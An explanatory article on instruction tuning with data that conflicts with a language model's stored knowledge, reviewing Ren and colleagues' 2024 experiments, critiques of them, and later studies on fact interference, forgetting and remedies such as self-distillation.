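# Instruction tuning on data that conflicts with what a language model already knows

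## Instruction tuning, stored knowledge and how the two were separated

To make an AI assistant, developers take a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text and train it further on requests paired with suitable responses. This stage, called instruction tuning, teaches the model to answer a request instead of merely continuing the text. The responses usually contain facts as well as demonstrating a manner of answering, and some of those facts contradict what the model learned earlier. In *Learning or Self-aligning?*, Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Meituan, found that models tuned on true answers that conflicted with their stored knowledge did worse on exam questions, on average, than models tuned on their own mistakes. They concluded that instruction tuning works mainly by teaching a model to express what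 it already knows. That view is close to the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that almost all of a model's knowledge and ability comes from the earlier training.

### Base models and what they know

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. During pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjust the weights when its predictions are wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Asked for the capital of Peru, it may reply "Lima", or it may write more geography questions, because in a quiz one question often follows another.

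Parametric knowledge is whatever a model can answer from its weights alone, without a source text. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), a paper on how models handle conflicting information, gives the minimal example of a model continuing the prompt "Paris is the capital of" with "France". If the prompt stated that Paris was the capital of Italy, an answer of "Italy" would draw on the context instead. Parametric knowledge also includes false answers. If the weights reliably produce the wrong date for a battle, that date is part of the model's parametric knowledge, and the 2024 study depends on this usage.

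Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning. Each training example contains an instruction and a desired response, and training makes the model more likely to produce that response. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning as standard practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training recipe that combines it with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of supplying them. Ren and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning.

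### Two lessons in one example

A training pair that asks which drug treats a condition, and answers with an option and a short justification, teaches a format (choose, then explain) and also states a fact of pharmacology. Ren and colleagues call such formats behavioural norms and such facts world knowledge, and they point out that ordinary instruction data binds the two tightly together. Developers of medical and legal chatbots have tuned models on specialist data expressly to add the facts. But a higher score on a medical exam doesn't show whether such a chatbot has learned some medicine or has learned to deliver medicine that was already in its pre-training text.

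They solved this by keeping the manner of answering fixed while varying data consistency, which is how far the training answers agree with the base model's parametric knowledge. This required them to establish how each base model would answer each question before any tuning.

### Probing and sorting the questions

Ren and colleagues used multiple-choice questions throughout because they make agreement easy to check. For medicine, they filtered the exam dataset MedMCQA to questions with an explanation and a single correct answer, then sampled 20,000 for training. The other training questions came from Xiezhi, a benchmark covering many academic fields, with 8,605 for history, 6,510 for jurisprudence and 4,805 for engineering.

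A base model does not reliably follow a bare instruction, so the researchers used a few-shot probe. They showed the model five solved questions from the same field, then a new question with the answer left blank, and treated the model's completion as its parametric knowledge. Because completions can change with the choice and order of the examples, the researchers kept only answers that the model gave with confidence above 0.5.

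An invented question shows how the sorting works. Which vitamin deficiency causes pellagra: (A) thiamine, (B) riboflavin, (C) niacin or (D) pyridoxine? The correct answer is C. Suppose that in the probe the model assigns a probability of 0.70 to B, 0.15 to C, 0.10 to A and 0.05 to D. Because B is above the 0.5 threshold, riboflavin counts as the model's parametric knowledge, even though it is wrong. The question then goes into two training sets with identical wording. Its answer is C in the incompatible set and B in the self-aligning set.

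An easier question is which organ secretes insulin. If the model assigns a probability of 0.90 to the pancreas, it is both confident and correct, so the question goes into the harmonious set with that answer. A question whose options have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 goes into no set, whichever option is true.

| Training set | Question | Answer in the training data | True? | Matches the base model? | Source of the explanation |
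|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonious | Insulin | Pancreas | Yes | Yes | MedMCQA (GPT-3.5 outside medicine) |
| Incompatible | Pellagra | Niacin | Yes | No | MedMCQA (GPT-3.5 outside medicine) |
| Self-aligning | Pellagra | Riboflavin | No | Yes | The base model itself |

The researchers repeated this for every pairing of field and base model, since each model makes its own errors. The base models, all from 2023, were Meta's LLaMA-2 in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B, from the French company Mistral. The three sets within each pairing are small and equal in size, ranging from 534 questions each (Mistral-7B, engineering) to 2,518 (LLaMA-2-70B, medicine). For Mistral-7B, a pool of 20,000 medical questions yielded sets of only 1,400.

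### Training and testing

A model trained only on multiple-choice questions may end up producing only answer letters. Ren and colleagues therefore added an explanation to every answer and mixed in an equal share of general instructions from a public collection of GPT-4 responses. For each combination of field and base model, all three sets used the same general examples, so these examples cannot explain a difference between the sets. Nobody had tested the general examples for agreement with the base model.

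Each run made three passes over the data in batches of 256 examples and computed the error only on the responses. The smallest run therefore made about a dozen weight updates and the largest about sixty. Training this light is normal for instruction tuning.

The researchers then tested each tuned model on three sets of questions. The first set came from the same source as the model's training data but was not used in training. The other two came from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions in dozens of subjects, with one set covering subjects in the training field and the other covering the rest. Medicine has eight MMLU subjects, including anatomy and virology, while engineering has only electrical engineering. Jurisprudence has fifteen, including econometrics, sociology and human sexuality, so a "same field" result for law is largely a result for the social sciences. The same-source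 test has 250 questions for every field except medicine, for which the paper gives 2,206 in its main text and 1,462 in its appendix.

The tuned models received no solved examples during testing. A base model might need five to bring out its stored knowledge, but tuning is supposed to make them unnecessary. Every score was accuracy, the share of questions for which the model chose the correct option.

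That score also shows that "aligning" in the study's title means bringing a model's responses to instructions into line with knowledge it already has. In debates about AI safety, the word usually concerns how a system behaves. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the literature contains many definitions, not all of them compatible. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish two senses. In one, a system is aligned if it reliably performs the tasks people give it, so even a cut in factual errors counts. In the other, a system is misaligned if it works towards undesirable effects in the world. The word is easy to misread in work on instruction tuning because textbooks such as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) present instruction tuning as a step in aligning models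 with human values.

The 2024 study measures only task performance and does not test for harmful or deceptive answers. One could reasonably worry about how a model behaves after training on 1,400 confidently wrong medical answers, each with a justification, but the accuracy scores cannot show whether that worry is warranted.

### A contradicted fact is not a missing one

Ren and colleagues present the confidence threshold as a technical precaution, but it also determines what kind of question the incompatible set contains. At a threshold of 0.5, the model's favoured wrong option must have a higher probability than all the other options combined, which excludes questions on which the model has no settled answer. The remaining questions are those the model gets confidently wrong by the standard of the probe, so the true answer contradicts one the model already favours instead of filling a gap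 in its knowledge.

This could matter because fine-tuning works by lowering the error −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the response in the training data. Suppose the model gives the same probabilities on the training prompt as on the probe. For the pellagra question, the true answer, niacin, would start with an error of −ln 0.15, or about 1.90. The model's own answer, riboflavin, would start at −ln 0.70, or about 0.36. A model with no knowledge of the answer, giving each option a probability of 0.25, would start at about 1.39 whichever option the training data gave.

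Training also pushes the two models' scores in different directions. The pressure on each option's score is proportional to the gap between its target (1 for the training answer, 0 for the others) and its current probability. Training the ignorant model on niacin pushes niacin up by 0.75 and each of the other options down by 0.25. Training the confidently wrong model pushes niacin up by 0.85 and riboflavin down by 0.70, so most of the downward pressure falls on one stored answer. Whether this damages anything else in the network has to be tested experimentally.

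Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) used a different test of what a model knows in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They also probed a base model with solved examples, but they used open questions and many more attempts. For each question, they wrote ten different prompts and collected the model's top answer and 16 random samples from each. They classified a fact as Unknown if the correct answer never appeared. For example, when asked where Benedict is located, the model guessed Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, among other answers, but never the correct one, Hubbard County. The model seems to have had no belief about the answer that conflicted with the truth. But a fact would also count as Unknown if the model gave the same wrong answer every time.

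Neither unknown facts nor contradicted facts are a subset of the other. If the model from the pellagra example kept its probability of 0.15 for niacin under all ten prompts, the right answer would almost certainly appear among 160 samples. Gekhman and colleagues would then classify the question as WeaklyKnown, while Ren and colleagues would treat it as a clear case of conflict. A result about unknown facts therefore does not necessarily apply to the incompatible set.

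*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) separates the two cases by sorting facts into familiar, novel and dissonant. The novel facts describe invented people about whom no model could have a prior belief, such as Sylvan Myrthil, whose mother tongue is "Sylvan". The dissonant facts are false statements that contradict true ones, whereas the incompatible set consists of true answers that contradict a model's false beliefs.

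It is less certain how firmly the models in the 2024 study held their wrong answers. A model that merely tends to choose the letter B would also pass a threshold of 0.5 on a single form of each question. *Task Matters* (2025), a study of conflicts between a model's memory and the text in its prompt, uses a stricter test, in which the model must give the same answer across several paraphrases and explicitly reject the opposite one. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) still uses multiple choice to establish what models know, but keeps only questions that every model in the study repeatedly answers correctly.

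### Who wrote the explanations

The sets also differ in where the explanations attached to their answers came from. For correct answers, in both the harmonious and the incompatible set, Ren and colleagues took the explanations from MedMCQA in medicine and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write them in the other three fields. Neither source would supply explanations for wrong answers, so for the self-aligning set they had the base model explain its own choices. They instructed the model to include nothing fake in its responses, even though the answers it had to explain were wrong.

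The training error covers both the explanation, which runs to many words, and the answer, which is a few words at most, so a model in these runs mostly learns to imitate explanatory prose. The base model already assigns a fairly high probability to prose it generated, so learning to reproduce that prose should require smaller changes to the weights than learning to write like a medical exam guide or GPT-3.5. The self-aligning and incompatible sets therefore contain the same questions but differ in both the answers and the source of the explanations. The harmonious and incompatible sets draw their explanations from the same sources but contain different questions, and the questions a model already gets right are probably easier.

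## What the 2024 experiments found and what they can show

Ren and colleagues ran four experiments with these training sets. In these experiments and later retests, "aligning" still means agreement with stored knowledge, not harmless or honest behavior.

### False answers that agree against true answers that conflict

The first experiment compared the three training sets across sixteen pairings of base model and field. The results below are averages of the sixteen accuracies on each test.

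| Test | Incompatible set (true, conflicting) | Self-aligning set (false, agreeing) | Harmonious set (true, agreeing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 37.8% | 43.1% | 49.1% |
| MMLU, same field | 41.4% | 51.2% | 56.0% |
| MMLU, other fields | 41.9% | 48.8% | 52.1% |

Models trained on the harmonious set outscored those trained on the incompatible set in all 48 comparisons, by an average of 11.27 points on the same-source test and 14.58 on the same-field test. Ren and colleagues report a gap of 14.57 points for the other fields, but the sixteen differences in their results average 10.24, so the published figure is probably an error.

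The self-aligning set beat the incompatible set by 5.25, 9.78 and 6.97 points on the three tests, even though all of its domain answers were false. It lost only 3 of the 48 comparisons. The largest loss was 4.82 points, for LLaMA-2-7B trained and tested on engineering, and the smallest was 0.80 points, or two questions out of 250. Some of the wins were very large. Mistral-7B scored 50.11% on MMLU's history questions after training on its own wrong answers, but only 29.35% after training on the incompatible history set, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

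Correct answers in the training data may still have helped. The harmonious set beat the self-aligning set in 46 of the 48 comparisons, but its questions were different and probably easier, so the cause of the advantage is unclear.

A more serious gap is that the results include no scores for the base models, so readers can't tell whether training on false answers improved a model or only damaged it less than training on true answers did. Ren and colleagues also give a single figure for each comparison, without indicating how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

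### Supplying the facts, and mixing the sets

If conflict with stored knowledge causes the damage, removing the need to learn the conflicting fact should undo some of it. For each question in the incompatible set, Ren and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write a short piece of evidence from which a layman could work out the answer, and they added it to the training prompt. The pellagra prompt, for example, might explain that the disease comes from a lack of niacin. The model can then work out the training answer from the prompt, regardless of what its weights store about vitamins.

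The tuned models received no such evidence at test time, but average accuracy across the three smaller base models still rose from 35.59% to 42.79%. LLaMA-2-7B gained about 8 percentage points, LLaMA-2-13B about 9 and Mistral-7B about 4, although Mistral-7B did slightly worse on the same-source test.

This comparison probably added evidence and removed explanations at the same time. In the templates that Ren and colleagues print, the ordinary training response contains an answer and an explanation, while the response in the evidence condition contains only the answer. If they trained on the templates as printed, the models in the evidence condition were also not trained to imitate several sentences of exam-guide or GPT-3.5 prose per question. A run with neither evidence nor explanation would show how much of the gain came from the shorter response, but they don't report one.

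In the third experiment, Ren and colleagues tested whether complete agreement with the base model is best by mixing the incompatible and self-aligning sets in varying proportions. A mixture most often did best, though the best proportion differed between fields and between base models. Training entirely on the model's own answers did not reliably do best, and training entirely on conflicting answers did badly, as before.

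The success of the mixtures is weak evidence that mixing helps. The number of models in the experiment implies six proportions for each pairing, four of them mixtures. If the purely incompatible set were always worst and the other five proportions differed only by noise, a mixture would win four times out of five. The experiment does show that making the data agree more closely with the model doesn't steadily improve the result, which led Ren and colleagues to look for another explanation.

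### Whether preserved knowledge explains success

They proposed that what matters is before-and-after consistency, meaning how closely the tuned model's answers agree with those the base model gave under the few-shot probe. To measure it, they ranked the options of each test question by the base model's probabilities and again by the tuned model's, computed the correlation between the two rankings, and averaged it over all the questions in a test. A value of 1 means that tuning left every ranking unchanged.

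In the pellagra example, the base model ranked riboflavin first, niacin second, thiamine third and pyridoxine last. Tuning that swaps the top two makes the answer correct, while tuning that swaps the bottom two leaves it wrong. The correlation with the original ranking is 0.8 in both cases.

Ren and colleagues calculated this consistency for 96 tuned models, one for each combination of three base models, four fields and eight mixing proportions. They then computed its partial correlation with the tuned models' accuracy, controlling for the base model's accuracy. To do this, they predicted both consistency and tuned accuracy from the base model's accuracy, subtracted the predictions, and correlated the remainders by rank.

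| Base model | Same source | Same field | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.27 (p = 0.14) | 0.19 (p = 0.30) | 0.21 (p = 0.24) |
| All three | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.48 |

All the correlations are statistically significant except those for LLaMA-2-7B. From these results, Ren and colleagues conclude that the essence of effective instruction tuning is keeping the model's parametric knowledge unchanged.

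The correlations can't support so strong a conclusion, because agreeing with a base model that does better than chance raises accuracy almost by arithmetic. Suppose that a base model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, and that tuning keeps a share *c* of its answers and turns the rest into random guesses. If the kept answers are as good as the base model's answers in general, they are right 60% of the time, and the guesses are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is then

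0.60*c* + 0.25(1 − *c*) = 0.25 + 0.35*c*.

A model that keeps all its answers scores 60%, one that keeps half scores 42.5%, and one that keeps none scores 25%. Consistency and accuracy rise together here whatever scrambled the answers, even if the cause was a badly chosen learning rate and no conflict of knowledge was involved. Controlling for base accuracy doesn't remove this correlation, because consistency (*c*) still varies among models tuned from the same base.

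The same arithmetic may explain why LLaMA-2-7B, the weakest model in the study, shows so little correlation. With a base accuracy of *b*, accuracy rises by *b* − 0.25 for each unit of agreement with the base model's answers, so a weak model gains little from agreement. At a base accuracy of 45%, the slope drops from 0.35 to 0.20, which noise hides more easily.

The correlations do show that the changes from tuning were, on balance, for the worse. If tuning had mostly corrected the base models' errors, the models that changed most would have scored best, and they didn't.

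Another measurement from the same experiment fits the conclusion poorly. Ren and colleagues computed the KL divergence between each tuned model's answer probabilities and those of its base model, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they differ more. For LLaMA-2-13B it was 0.68 after self-aligning training and 0.34 after incompatible training. For LLaMA-2-7B it was 0.93 and 0.51. The self-aligning data moved both models further from their base models, yet it produced higher average scores than the incompatible data, by about 12 points for the 13B model and 3 points for the 7B model. Only Mistral-7B followed the expected order, and narrowly (0.34 after self-aligning training against 0.37 after incompatible training). For all three base models, however, the best-scoring tuned version had the smallest divergence.

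Ren and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own answers makes its probabilities sharper. The probability a model assigns to riboflavin might rise from 0.70 to 0.99, for example, which would change the distribution a lot without changing the ranking of the options. This is plausible, but it means that the knowledge a successful model preserves must be that ranking, which determines its accuracy.

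A better test is to undo some of the change and see whether accuracy recovers. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, using free-answer questions about facts from Wikipedia. They trained LLaMA-3-8B on 1,920 facts it had never produced correctly in repeated probing, and it scored 44.96% on questions about similar topics. When they reset the 20% of its weights that had changed most to their original values, with no further training, the score rose to 54.81%. Doing the same to a model trained on the facts it knew best raised its score by less, from 55.22% to 58.66%. Some of the changes were necessary, since resetting 60% of the weights left every model below 2%.

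This is causal evidence that excess changes to the weights reduce accuracy. It doesn't show that contradiction causes those changes, because the facts a model never gets right include some it simply doesn't know as well as some that conflict with what it believes. Ye and colleagues also found, as expected from the mixtures, that the best-known facts weren't the best training data. LLaMA-3-8B reached 57.53% accuracy after training on 1,920 examples of moderately familiar facts, compared with 53.93% for the best-known facts.

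### A habit of avoiding the first choice

The damage may have a simpler explanation. In every question in the incompatible set, the correct answer differs from the one the model would have picked. A model could therefore reduce its training error across the whole set by giving its original choice a lower probability, without learning the facts in the questions.

On a test where the base model was right 60% of the time, a model that always rejected its first choice and guessed among the other three options would score (1 − 0.60)/3, or about 13%. This account also predicts that the incompatible set should come last, because training on either the harmonious or the self-aligning set rewards the first choice. It also applies to the second experiment, because evidence in the prompt makes the correct answer the model's first choice during training.

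None of the incompatible models in the 2024 study scored below 28%, so none had fully learned the habit. A partly learned habit would be hard to distinguish from lost knowledge. The different sources of the explanations could also be a cause, since Ren and colleagues did not repeat their three-way comparison without explanations.

In *KaFT*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran an independent test that helps with both problems. They trained on medical exam questions with an answer and no explanation, reported base-model scores, and detected conflict more carefully. For each of the 10,178 training questions in the MedQA dataset, they shuffled the options into ten different orders and sampled ten answers for each order. The conflict score is the share of these 100 answers that are correct, so, despite its name, a high score means little conflict. On the pellagra question, a model that picks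 riboflavin wherever it appears would score near 0, while one that always picks option B would score about 0.25, because niacin would be option B in about a quarter of the orders.

Zhong and colleagues sorted the questions by this score, divided them into quarters and trained a separate model on each. Training on the most conflicting quarter lowered the four base models' average results on six medical exams, three in English and three in Chinese, by 19 to 43 percentage points. LLaMA3-8B fell from 54.16% to 27.16%, but scored 54.38% after training on a random quarter of the same size. Training only on firmly conflicting answers therefore makes a model perform worse than no training at all, which the 2024 results could not establish.

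The harm depends heavily on how consistent the model's errors are. When Zhong and colleagues used the model's single most likely answers to pick the conflicting quarter, LLaMA3-8B tuned on that quarter scored only 5.4 points lower than when tuned on the random quarter, instead of 27.2 points lower. This selection method is closer to the 2024 probe, though it lacks the probe's confidence threshold.

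Zhong and colleagues also divided the MedQA test questions into four groups by conflict. After training on the most conflicting quarter of the data, LLaMA3-8B scored 28.93% on the most conflicting group, then 27.99%, 25.79% and 25.08% as conflict decreased. MedQA has four-option and five-option versions, but the prompt printed in the paper has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model was close to that level on every group, including on questions that it got 98.75% right when trained on the least conflicting quarter instead. They take its higher score on the most conflicting group as a sign that it learned from the conflicting data, but 28.93% is only slightly above guessing. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 23.72% for the whole test, lower than the roughly 27% that these four scores imply.

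This pattern looks more like random answering, or a fixed preference for one letter, than a pure habit of avoiding the model's first choice. That habit would give nearly 0% on the easiest questions and about a third on the hardest. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B, by contrast, fell from 48.94% to 15.63% on MedQA after tuning, and from 62.79% to 14.72% on the medical parts of MMLU. Dropping its first choice and guessing among the rest would have produced 17.0% and 12.4%. LLaMA3-3B also ended below 20% on both tests. A model that had only forgotten the answers should score at the level of guessing, so unless the correct answers are very unevenly spread over the letters, these two models had learned to avoid answers they still favoured.

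### Conflicting examples in an ordinary training set

Few developers would train a model only on questions it gets wrong, so Zhong and colleagues also compared ways of handling the most conflicting quarter of the full MedQA training set. Ordinary tuning keeps that quarter unchanged. The alternatives were to remove it, replace its answers with the model's own (the self-aligning method), or give its conflicting examples less weight. The table gives average accuracy on the six medical exams.

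| Base model | Ordinary tuning | Conflicting quarter removed | Self-aligning | Less weight on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 46.61% | 48.22% | 47.34% | 49.01% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 64.19% | 64.50% | 64.67% | 65.25% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 54.62% | 55.33% | 55.55% | 55.96% |
| LLaMA3-3B | 47.22% | 46.98% | 46.88% | 48.30% |

The self-aligning method beat ordinary tuning in three of the four models, by less than one point each time. On MedQA, the exam that the training data came from, it did worse than ordinary tuning in all four models, by 0.5 to 4.2 points.

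Self-aligning fared worse still when Zhong and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B on the history, engineering and law questions that Ren and colleagues had collected. Its average score on tests in the three fields was lower than ordinary tuning's by 4.80 points after training on history, 2.67 after engineering and 3.20 after law. Removing the conflicting quarter of the training data also lowered all three averages. Ordinary tuning on the history data, including the conflicting facts, raised the base model's score from 53.47% to 65.87%. These results count against the view of Ren and colleagues that learning conflicting facts brings little or no benefit. Such facts can be useful when they make up a minority of the training data, even though performance collapses when a model is trained on nothing else.

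The weighting method multiplies each example's training error by 0.1 if the example is in the most conflicting quarter, 0.5 if it is in the next quarter and 1 if it is in either of the other two. Conflicting examples still push the model towards the true answer, but less strongly. Weighting beat ordinary tuning by 1.1 to 2.4 points on the medical exams and beat removal by 0.6 to 1.3. Zhong and colleagues chose these weights by comparing nine combinations on the same exams, which probably exaggerates the gains a little. With the history, engineering and law data, weighting beat ordinary tuning by about one point.

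A similar method works when models write their own answers instead of choosing among options. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes weighting each training example by how often the base model answered its question correctly in five attempts, from one sixth if it never did to 1 if it always did. Average accuracy over three datasets rose from 38.0% to 39.2% for Llama 3.2-3B and from 39.8% to 41.2% for Qwen2.5-3B. Tuning Llama 3.2-3B only on the examples it already knew worked less well than ordinary tuning on two of the three datasets.

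The truth of the training data matters more for longer answers than the 2024 comparison might suggest. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 3,468 requests and checked the claims it then made about 500 real-world entities. After ordinary tuning, web evidence supported 76.6% of the claims. This fell to 73.0% when the training set instead used the base model's own responses to requests for factual knowledge, errors included. It rose to 84.2% when they kept the original reference answers but deleted claims that the base model could not consistently recall. However, the resulting model declined to answer about 55 of the entities, compared with 2 after ordinary tuning, and made about a quarter fewer supported claims in total.

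## Lost facts and misaligned behaviour after training against a model's beliefs

Training a model against what it already knows can damage it in two ways. It may get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly, a loss of accuracy like the one Ren and colleagues measured. It may also start giving harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to its training data. Only the second is misalignment in the usual AI safety sense.

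### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

Much of the work on lost facts starts from an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They trained Google's PaLM 2-S on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, meaning facts the model had never produced when probed. The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones slowly. It performed best after five to ten passes over the data, when it had learned few of the unknown facts, and leaving them out of the training set made almost no difference at that point. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had become worse at other questions. When half the training set was unknown facts, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between those two points. When the whole set was unknown facts, accuracy on the facts the model had known best fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

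Kaplan and colleagues rebuilt this experiment with open models to find out why the loss happens. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it reliably knew and 8,000 unknown ones, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They then tested it on other facts that it had reliably known before training but that were not in the training data. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts.

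Trained without the unknown facts, the model finished at 95.8%, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the loss. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, finished 11 to 12 points below versions trained only on known facts. Losses were larger for facts that the base models got right only some of the time, at 18 to 21 points across the three models.

### Why Bergadena disturbs Milan

Such a loss might occur because training on unknown facts teaches a model to guess, because the new facts use up limited storage, or because they interfere with similar facts already stored. To distinguish these explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as Bergadena, which combines Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

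Learning a million realistic names lowered the model's score on the held-out facts by 39 points, while learning a million identifiers lowered it by about 4. The model learned both kinds completely, so a habit of guessing or a shortage of storage should have done similar harm in both cases.

Their explanation is that the model keeps new and old facts in the same weights. Inside the network, each place name becomes a long list of numbers, and similar names get similar lists. The model combines a place's numbers with its weights to give each country a score, and it answers with the highest-scoring country. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece changes the weights so that Bergadena's numbers give Greece a higher score. Milan's numbers are similar and pass through the same weights, so Greece's score for Milan rises too. For one training step, the formula is

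change in a country's score for Milan = push towards that country × overlap between Bergadena and Milan.

The push depends on the new answer, the model's current error and the learning rate, but not on Milan. The overlap, which is the dot product of the two lists of numbers, determines how much of the push reaches Milan.

In an invented example, Italy leads Greece by 1.0 in the scores for Milan, and learning about Bergadena raises Greece's score by 1.5 relative to Italy's. If the overlap is 0.8, Greece gains 1.2 on Italy for Milan, and the model places Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.1, Greece gains only 0.15, and the answer stays correct. This also explains why less certain facts are more easily lost, since their correct answers have smaller leads.

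New facts push the model towards many different countries, so their effects partly cancel. The remaining random scatter grows with the square root of the number of new facts, so a hundred times as many facts produce about ten times the scatter. More overlap increases the scatter further.

Kaplan and colleagues then tested intermediate degrees of overlap by replacing one or two pieces of each realistic name with pieces of random identifiers. They trained on 10,000 facts of each kind. The similarity figures below compare the invented places with real cities inside the base model, before any fine-tuning.

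| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Held-out accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Realistic, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The loss of facts follows the predicted order but rises much faster than the similarity. Fully realistic names have 1.6 times the similarity of random identifiers and cause the model to lose about five times as many facts. Some disproportion makes sense, because a fact is lost only when another answer becomes more likely. Kaplan and colleagues claim only that their formula predicts the order.

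Interference may not explain all of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts of one type, such as where places are, also raised errors on other types, such as who founded an organisation. In their regression, learning a training set made up entirely of unknown facts lowers accuracy by 8.3 points on the same types of fact and 3.0 points on other types. They took the errors on other types as a sign that the model was learning to give answers it had no basis for. The test with invented places covers only one type of fact, so it cannot rule this out. Interference could explain most of the harm to similar facts, and a more general habit of giving baseless answers could explain the rest.

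A wrong answer also doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on invented biographies, then on new ones whose answers resembled those of only half the old set. Recall of the other half collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those biographies, and then slowly declined. Early training on the new biographies had shifted all the stored representations in one direction, which hid the old facts without erasing them. Subtracting that shift removed the collapse.

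O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, found similar traces after teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts one at a time. In 54 cases the model later failed every question about a fact. Training had raised the probability the model gave to a statement of that fact, and the model typically still kept 69% of that increase.

### Blocking new facts, or learning them with less damage

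If new facts cause the loss, one remedy is to stop the model from learning them. Kaplan and colleagues did this by updating only the attention layers, which carry information between the words of a text, and freezing the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still learned the question format and kept 93.1% accuracy on held-out facts, but it learned only 1% of the unknown facts. Updating only the feed-forward layers gave nearly the same result as ordinary training. In the two larger models, freezing the feed-forward layers was not enough, and they had to restrict training to a single weight matrix in each attention layer.

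Self-distillation lets the model learn new facts while limiting how much it forgets of what it already knew. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one pass on known facts to teach the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on all the facts, adding a penalty when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% in ordinary training, and its accuracy on held-out facts ended only about 2 points below its peak.

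Penalizing changes to the weights themselves worked much less well. This fits the interference account, because a small weight change can still shift a rival answer's score.

Ren and colleagues claim that successful instruction tuning keeps a model's knowledge unchanged. Their evidence was a correlation, whereas self-distillation directly limits how far the model's outputs move. Self-distillation preserved accuracy on old facts while the model learned thousands of new ones, so a model can keep what it knows and still learn new facts.

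Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset in which facts appear only incidentally. They measured reply quality with AlpacaEval, which uses another model to compare the replies with reference answers.

| Training of Qwen2.5-1.5B | Held-out facts correct at the end | Drop from the peak | Replies preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0% | – | 38.8% |
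| Ordinary | 79.5% | 7.4 points | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 1.7 points | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 0.9 points | 47.2% |

Ordinary training reached the peak of 86.9% after three of its five passes. Instruction tuning had by then improved recall by about five points, and recall fell only after that. The final score was only 2.6 points below the base model's, or about six of the 229 test questions, so the evidence for a net loss is weak. Differences of one or two points in preferred replies are also within the variation between runs.

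### Contradicted facts may do more damage than missing ones

A model may not know a fact and still believe nothing that contradicts it, so interference may not explain all the damage that Ren and colleagues found.

Slow interference from newly learned facts also seems unlikely to have had such a large effect so quickly in the 2024 runs. The training setups differ too much for a direct comparison, but Qwen2.5-1.5B received about 1,000 weight updates in each pass and kept its old facts through the first one or two passes, whereas the 2024 runs made at most about sixty updates in total. Gekhman and colleagues regard the 2024 results as support for their own, although unknown facts did almost no harm early in training in their experiments.

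Clemente and colleagues directly compared training on new facts with training on contradictory ones in GPT-2 and GPT-J, two much older models. They taught a model 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more that contradicted nothing. With ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-2 Small kept about 93% accuracy on the first 2,000. When they then trained it on statements contradicting the later 1,000, it also lost much of the first 2,000, which were unrelated. Its accuracy on those fell below 60% even with only 10 to 100 contradictions.

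The effect persisted when training updated only the rarely used parts of the network, and larger models showed the same tendency. So contradiction itself seems to cause additional harm, although the experiment used false statements to overwrite facts the model had only recently learned.

Contradictory material can also damage skills. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) describes fine-tuning chat models on 5,000 invented news articles that changed facts about the world. The models' scores for following instructions fell by roughly 8 to 15 points, while their scores on tests of general knowledge barely changed. The skills that declined most were generally those that had improved most when developers turned the base model into an assistant. Training on specialised biomedical documents did similar damage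 to some models, so contradiction was probably not the only cause.

### Harmless false answers and harmful conduct

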